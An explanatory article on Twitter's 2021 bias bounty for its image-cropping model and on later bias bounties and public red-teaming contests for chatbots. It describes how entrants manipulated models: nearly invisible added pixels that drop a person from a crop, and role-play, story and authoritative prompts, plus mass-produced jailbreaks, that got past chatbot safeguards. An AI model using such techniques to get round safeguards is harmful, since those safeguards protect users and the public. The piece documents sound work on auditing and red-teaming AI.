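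Matt Davis, who entered as mattjdavis and did not win a prize, compared 12 languages in all 66 possible pairs. Davis was thinking of street signs and shopfronts that carry several languages, where a crop could erase one community's writing. Davis reported that the model had a "dramatic preference" for the Latin-alphabet languages (English, Vietnamese, Swahili and Spanish) over languages such as Chinese and Arabic.

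The text images differed in width, so Davis made another set with matched widths. The preference for Latin script remained, with a p-value of 0.016. If script made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 60 experiments. A rank test on 12 languages, for example, would give the same p-value if the four Latin-alphabet languages came first, second, fourth and fifth.

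Text width therefore cannot fully explain Pakzad's result. The evidence is still weaker than 66 pairs suggests, because each language appears in 11 of them and four of the languages share the Latin alphabet. If something about the typeface made Latin letters stand out, it would raise the scores of all four. Tamil, which has its own script, also scored high. This counts against the idea that the model had simply learned to favour Western writing, and suggests that the shape or density of the letters matters. Repeating the test in several typefaces per script would help to separate these possibilities.

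Pakzad and Davis both found that Twitter's cropping algorithm favored English text over Arabic. Pakzad's memes are closer to what people post, but Davis's pairs are better controlled. Together, the two entries are stronger evidence of this bias than Pakzad's alone.

### Emoji and nearly invisible changes

Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for the most innovative entry by testing emoji. Many emoji of people and hands come in several skin tones, and di Cicco found that the model was more likely to keep the lighter ones in the crop. Leow thinks this somewhat supports the winning entry, and it does on skin colour. Two versions of an emoji have the same outline and expression, so the comparison avoids the problem that several traits change together in generated faces. It shows that lightness can matter without any difference in age, weight or gender.

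The background could still explain the result. An emoji stands out more against a contrasting background, so a preference that held on both dark and pale pictures would be much more convincing than one found on dark pictures alone. Twitter concluded instead that well-meaning changes to a photo can alter which parts the model rates as salient, so someone who adds an emoji to a group picture may move the crop without knowing it.

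The prize for the most generalisable entry went to an anonymous entrant who changed which part of an image the model selected by adding pixels that viewers would hardly notice. In its September review, Twitter described the technique as padding around the image that let a user avoid the automatic crop.

Under the rubric, this is an intentional harm, unlike those the other winners reported. A malicious user could make the preview of a group photo leave out a particular person while the full picture looked untouched. Cutting the person out by hand before posting would be obvious to anyone who opened the photo.

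The technique also has a harmless use: people whom the model tends to crop out could use it to stay in the frame. The prize name fits the method better than the finding, because many kinds of image-recognition networks are sensitive to tiny changes in pixels. The entry is therefore not evidence that Twitter's model was unusually weak.

### Twitter's review in September

In Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge*, posted on 21 September 2021, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, a user researcher at the company, reviewed the entries. They wrote that the results had confirmed their view that "we can't solve these challenges alone". The contest had turned up a wide range of problems in a short time. ZDNet reports that, besides the winning topics, entrants examined effects on veterans and religious groups. Yee and Font Peradejordi noted that work on bias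 usually focuses on race and gender and on Western countries, and they were especially pleased to receive several entries about the Global South.

Twitter's own study had covered two races, two genders and the cropping of women's bodies. Within a week, outside entrants had extended the list to hair colour, height in the frame, writing script and emoji. Even the weaker entries gave Twitter's researchers something specific to check.

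Yee and Font Peradejordi also concluded that the biases seemed to come from the saliency model itself and that the model had often learned them from its training data. They pointed out that other developers use the same public eye-tracking data and might find similar faults in their own products. The warning is sensible, but the entries do not establish the cause of the biases, since entrants had no gaze records from Twitter to check. Twitter trained a smaller network to imitate larger ones, which might also have introduced errors. Contrast between a face and its background could explain several of the results even if people's gaze is not biased.

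Rich Harang, a machine-learning researcher who volunteered for the AI Village, told The Register that Twitter now had the same problem as everyone who runs a bug bounty, "how to fix what the participants found". The Register then learned that Twitter would phase out the software instead of repairing the model.

Kulynych would probably have approved of that choice. He had warned that a company which only fixes bias assumes the system should exist, and that facial recognition could threaten privacy even if it treated every group alike.

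A Twitter spokesperson told ZDNet that the contest was meant to reward the people who do this work and to learn about the harms such a model can cause, not to find further changes to make to the product. The company planned to bring parts of the contest into its internal processes, the spokesperson said. Asked whether there would be another bounty, the spokesperson said Twitter hoped such programmes would become "more community-driven" and urged other companies to run their own.

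## Bias bounties and public AI testing after 2021

When it announced the contest, Twitter said it wanted to "set a precedent at Twitter, and in the industry". Rumman Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she expected the competition to become a permanent rewards programme at the company, although that would take a lot of investment. In November 2021, Platformer warned that teams like hers were vulnerable to budget cuts or a reorganisation.

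Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. Mass layoffs began the following week and, according to Gizmodo, started with the META team. About half a dozen members, including Chowdhury, posted that they had lost their jobs, and at least one suggested that the whole team was being cut. Fortune (2023) describes cuts to AI ethics teams at other technology companies around the same time, though Microsoft, Meta and Google told the magazine that ethics remained central to their AI research. Twitter has not held another public bias bounty, according to Kucenko and colleagues.

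### The contests that followed

Kucenko, Dennler and He searched for bias bounties up to November 2024 and found five programmes, including Twitter's. Another is a commercial service from the security company Bugcrowd. Its clients privately hire vetted testers and pay them according to the severity of the biases they find. The table lists the other three, along with two public tests of chatbots at DEF CON that the survey does not count as bias bounties.

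| Contest | Task | Access | Prizes | Link to Twitter's contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group | 15,000 computer-generated faces | $16,000 | Same organisers |
| Generative Red Team Challenge, 2023 | Make chatbots misbehave on 21 set topics | Eight models, by chat | Graphics cards | Same venue; Chowdhury among the organisers |
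| US Defense Department, 2024 | Find discriminatory replies from a chatbot | One model, by chat | $24,000 | None documented |
| Generative Red Team 2, 2024 | Show that a chatbot falls short of its documentation | One open model, by chat or code | $7,400 paid out of $10,000 | Same venue |
| Humane Intelligence, from 2024 | Varied by challenge | Datasets | About $10,000 for each of the first three sets | Chowdhury led it until 2025 |

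The Bias Buccaneers contest is the most direct successor to Twitter's. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams helped found the non-profit that ran it, and in the OECD's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties* they present it as the start of a continuing series after Twitter's one-off event. Twitter and other companies helped plan the contest, which opened on 20 October 2022, about two weeks before Twitter dismissed its META team.

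The new contest asked people to build a model, whereas Twitter's entrants had looked for harm in a company's product. The organisers scored the models mainly on their accuracy, how evenly that accuracy was spread across groups, and the efficiency of their code. A good labelling model could help an auditor check whether a photo collection leaves some people out, but the contest did not test any system that a company was using on the public.

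The founders were mostly funding the programme themselves and hoped to hold at least two more contests in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of the winners and no later contest, and the group's website no longer worked.

### Testing by conversation

Chowdhury later led another non-profit, Humane Intelligence. In August 2023 it joined the AI Village and the non-profit SeedAI in running the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. In a White House post, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls the challenge the first public event of its kind. It drew 2,244 people, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

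Participants had 50 minutes to attempt the tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to make a chatbot claim a qualification it could not have, such as being a licensed therapist. Nobody needed to write code, which removed a barrier that had kept many people out of Twitter's contest. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to the slide deck *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

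OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary of more than 17,000 conversations. Asking a model to play a role or write a story often got past its safeguards. Participants could also get a model to agree with something false by speaking with authority about the subject. Ordinary users who tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions may likewise steer it unintentionally towards the answer they want. The models usually matched the harmfulness of the user's message and occasionally calmed the exchange.

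The conversations in the data were not labelled by company. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied models with extra safety filters. The results therefore describe chatbots in general and cannot show which company had the worst problem.

Testing chatbots also required different evidence. Twitter's entrants could edit an image and compare the scores, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its answer depends on everything the user has already typed. One offensive reply is therefore little evidence of how often such replies occur. If a chatbot fails in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and 2,000 testers will find many failures even in a very good model.

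*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 event at DEF CON where 495 participants wrote 200 reports over two days on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each report had to show that OLMo fell short of a claim in its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious. Software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not report OLMo's failures and hide its successes.

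A panel that included the institute's own staff judged the reports and returned most of them at the first stage, usually because they showed a single instance of a known weakness. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for a striking single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic fault. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The panel stopped paying $50 for these at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated first by the rejections and later by the rule change, but learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350.

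*Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the event's attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction. CSET was not neutral, since one of its fellows had won the prize for the best single submission, as he recounts in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. But the change was an improvement, because a participant in 2023 could succeed with one bad reply, whereas the larger payments in 2024 required a pattern of them.

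Entrants in the Defense Department's bounty, also held in 2024, tried to get a model to give biased replies relevant to military work. The contest was open to anyone in the United States and ran for about six weeks. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize by showing that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were male. Everyone who passed the qualifying stage received $250. The top three prizes totaled $16,000, leaving enough money for 32 of these payments. Twitter had paid five entrants.

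The department announced the bounty as the first of two, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about the second. They also record no organisers in common with Twitter's contest, so the two may be similar only because both imitated bug bounties. The same applies to the AI Audit Challenge, which offered first prizes of $25,000 (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge*).

### Humane Intelligence's series

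Humane Intelligence announced ten bias bounties in 2024, with support from Google's charitable arm. The first reused data from the 2023 DEF CON event. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts that drew harmful replies, while advanced entrants built a model to predict which prompts would do so. Entrants in later challenges had to detect far-right propaganda in images or, in one held with the Indian Forest Service, recommend sites for planting trees. The forestry challenge had a level that required only a position paper, and its winners included people from ecology, while winners of the earlier challenges mostly had technical backgrounds.

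In October 2025 Humane Intelligence opened a fourth set of challenges, on making video conferencing more accessible to neurodivergent people, with a design track as well as a machine-learning one, according to its *Programs and services*. This was the last bounty the organisation hosted itself. It planned to move the programme in 2026 to Zindi, a platform for data science contests, and to run a bounty on how moderation software handles intimate images from different cultures. By then Chowdhury had stepped down as chief executive to form a separate company with the same name. The non-profit was still raising money for future bounties, according to its *Our History & Milestones*.

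In the three challenges that Kucenko and colleagues examined, entrants worked on datasets and had no access to a company's model. A non-profit could run such contests more easily because it needed no company's permission and could score many entries automatically against known answers. But the contests were further from Twitter's original idea of letting outsiders examine a product that affected them.

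### Paying for a better model

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth worked out how much of the judging could be automated. Under their scheme, an entrant submits a rule that identifies a group the current model serves badly and a new model that does better for that group. The new model shows that the current one could be improved for that group. Poor results alone don't show this, since a face recognition system, for example, may do badly on partly covered faces simply because nobody can do much better.

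The value of an entry is the group's share of all cases multiplied by the cut in its error rate:

value = *μ* × Δ

Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 30% to 20%. Then *μ* is 0.05, Δ is 0.10, and the overall error rate falls by 0.005, or half a percentage point.

Software checks the claim on examples with known answers that the entrant has not seen. If the improvement holds, the software uses the new model for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else. If a later entry would reduce accuracy for an earlier group, the software returns that group to the version that was more accurate for it, so improving accuracy for one group does not have to reduce it for another.

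Paying in proportion to value also caps the total cost, because every accepted entry lowers the overall error rate, which cannot go below zero. A company that starts with a 28% error rate and pays $1,000 for each percentage point removed will owe at most $28,000.

The researchers tried a simplified version on 83 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in 36 teams on predictions from US census data. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than those that relied on automation alone. One of the most successful teams cut the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 updates.

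Almost all of that gain came from the first two updates, which replaced the original model with one for men and another for women and brought the error rate down to 17.0%. This suggests that the original model was crude, rather than that the team had found a neglected minority. The other 13 updates lowered the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points in total. The trial left out the framework's protection against overfitting, where a model does well on the test examples by chance, so the smallest gains may not be real.

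One of those updates cut the error rate for people over 30 who worked unpaid in a family business from 22.6% to 14.5%, but they made up only 0.2% of the data. Under the payment rule, the entry for men would have earned about 350 times as much. Twitter's rubric penalized entries about small groups only slightly, but this rule pays one-tenth as much for the same improvement in a group one-tenth the size.

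The method also needs correct answers to measure against. Census data record whether a person has a job, so a prediction is either right or wrong. When a photo shows two people and only one fits in the preview, neither choice is correct. Twitter could have treated the eye-tracking data as the correct answers, but if the people in those studies looked at white faces more, a model that copied them perfectly would have had no errors. The method also cannot detect bias against a group that is missing from the data. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only a narrow, technical kind of bias, while Twitter's judges could consider any harm that an entrant described.

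### Do bounties reduce harm?

The evidence that bounties find problems is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce harm. One of the best documented effects comes from the 2024 DEF CON event, where the panel paid for reports that justified a change to OLMo's documentation. A clearer warning may help people who read it, but it doesn't change the model. Twitter stopped using its cropping model, but it had begun to do so before the contest.

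*Bound by the Bounty* argues that ownership is the root of the problem. Some of its authors had entered Twitter's contest and thought the rubric missed common harms to queer people. Its authors also included Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, who had helped run the contest. In 2022 the group asked nine teams at an academic conference on fairness in computing to redesign bias bounties. Six teams raised the risks of taking part in a bounty or in the AI systems themselves. People who report a harm may have to reveal that they are queer, and those who look for abuse are exposed to it.

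Participants wanted communities to run the bounties and to be able to veto an AI system. One team suggested that local youth centres could look after the data while technology companies supplied only the tools. The paper concludes that bounties "cannot be an effective auditing process" unless communities own them. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, and all the participants were attending a specialist conference. Twitter's contest also counts against it, because entrants documented harms to wheelchair users and readers of Arabic even though a company owned the bounty.

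The argument for community ownership is much stronger when applied to what happens after a contest. Twitter could decide which findings to act on, and its new owner could fire the people responsible for following up on them. But community ownership would not by itself give testers access to a company's model. The Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence were independent of any one company, and their entrants mostly worked on datasets.

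*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) accompanies a paper in which they and 32 co-authors called on AI developers to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and to pay bounties for flaws. They also proposed a central body to pass each report to every company affected, because researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when several share it.

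Most advocates see bounties as one check among several. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League told Tech Brew that companies also need internal teams that examine a system at every stage, outside auditors and substantial regulation. In Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination*, Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, welcomed Twitter's recognition that an internal team is often not enough. Chowdhury told ITPro Today that public red teaming similarly brings in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team. Using bounties alongside other checks seems right, because a crowd can notice a harm that a company's staff never thought of, but someone inside still has to measure it and have the authority to fix it.

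### Why companies did not follow

The research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022. In October 2025, Kucenko and colleagues reported that Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool, even though the British government and the US standards agency NIST had recommended the idea.

The paper lists several reasons for companies not to offer bias bounties. A bounty can look like an admission of bias, and the press may report the faults and ignore the company's decision to look for them, as much of the coverage of Twitter's contest did. Staff have to check every report, and large rewards attract careless reports. The findings may also require a company to rebuild or abandon a product.

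Companies and their contractors pay outsiders to attack AI models, but mainly to test for security flaws and misuse. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $25,000 for a way around the model's biological safeguards. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest for breaking AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That is about four times the $76,900 offered by all the public bias contests in the 2025 survey combined. Microsoft chose to work with universities and regional experts instead of holding an open contest (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

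Checking reports has also become harder. In July 2026 the software platform GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A bias bounty would face the same problem, and its reports take longer to judge. Kucenko and colleagues had already warned that companies might tighten their entry rules to keep out poor submissions, which could exclude people who cannot code but know the harm first-hand.
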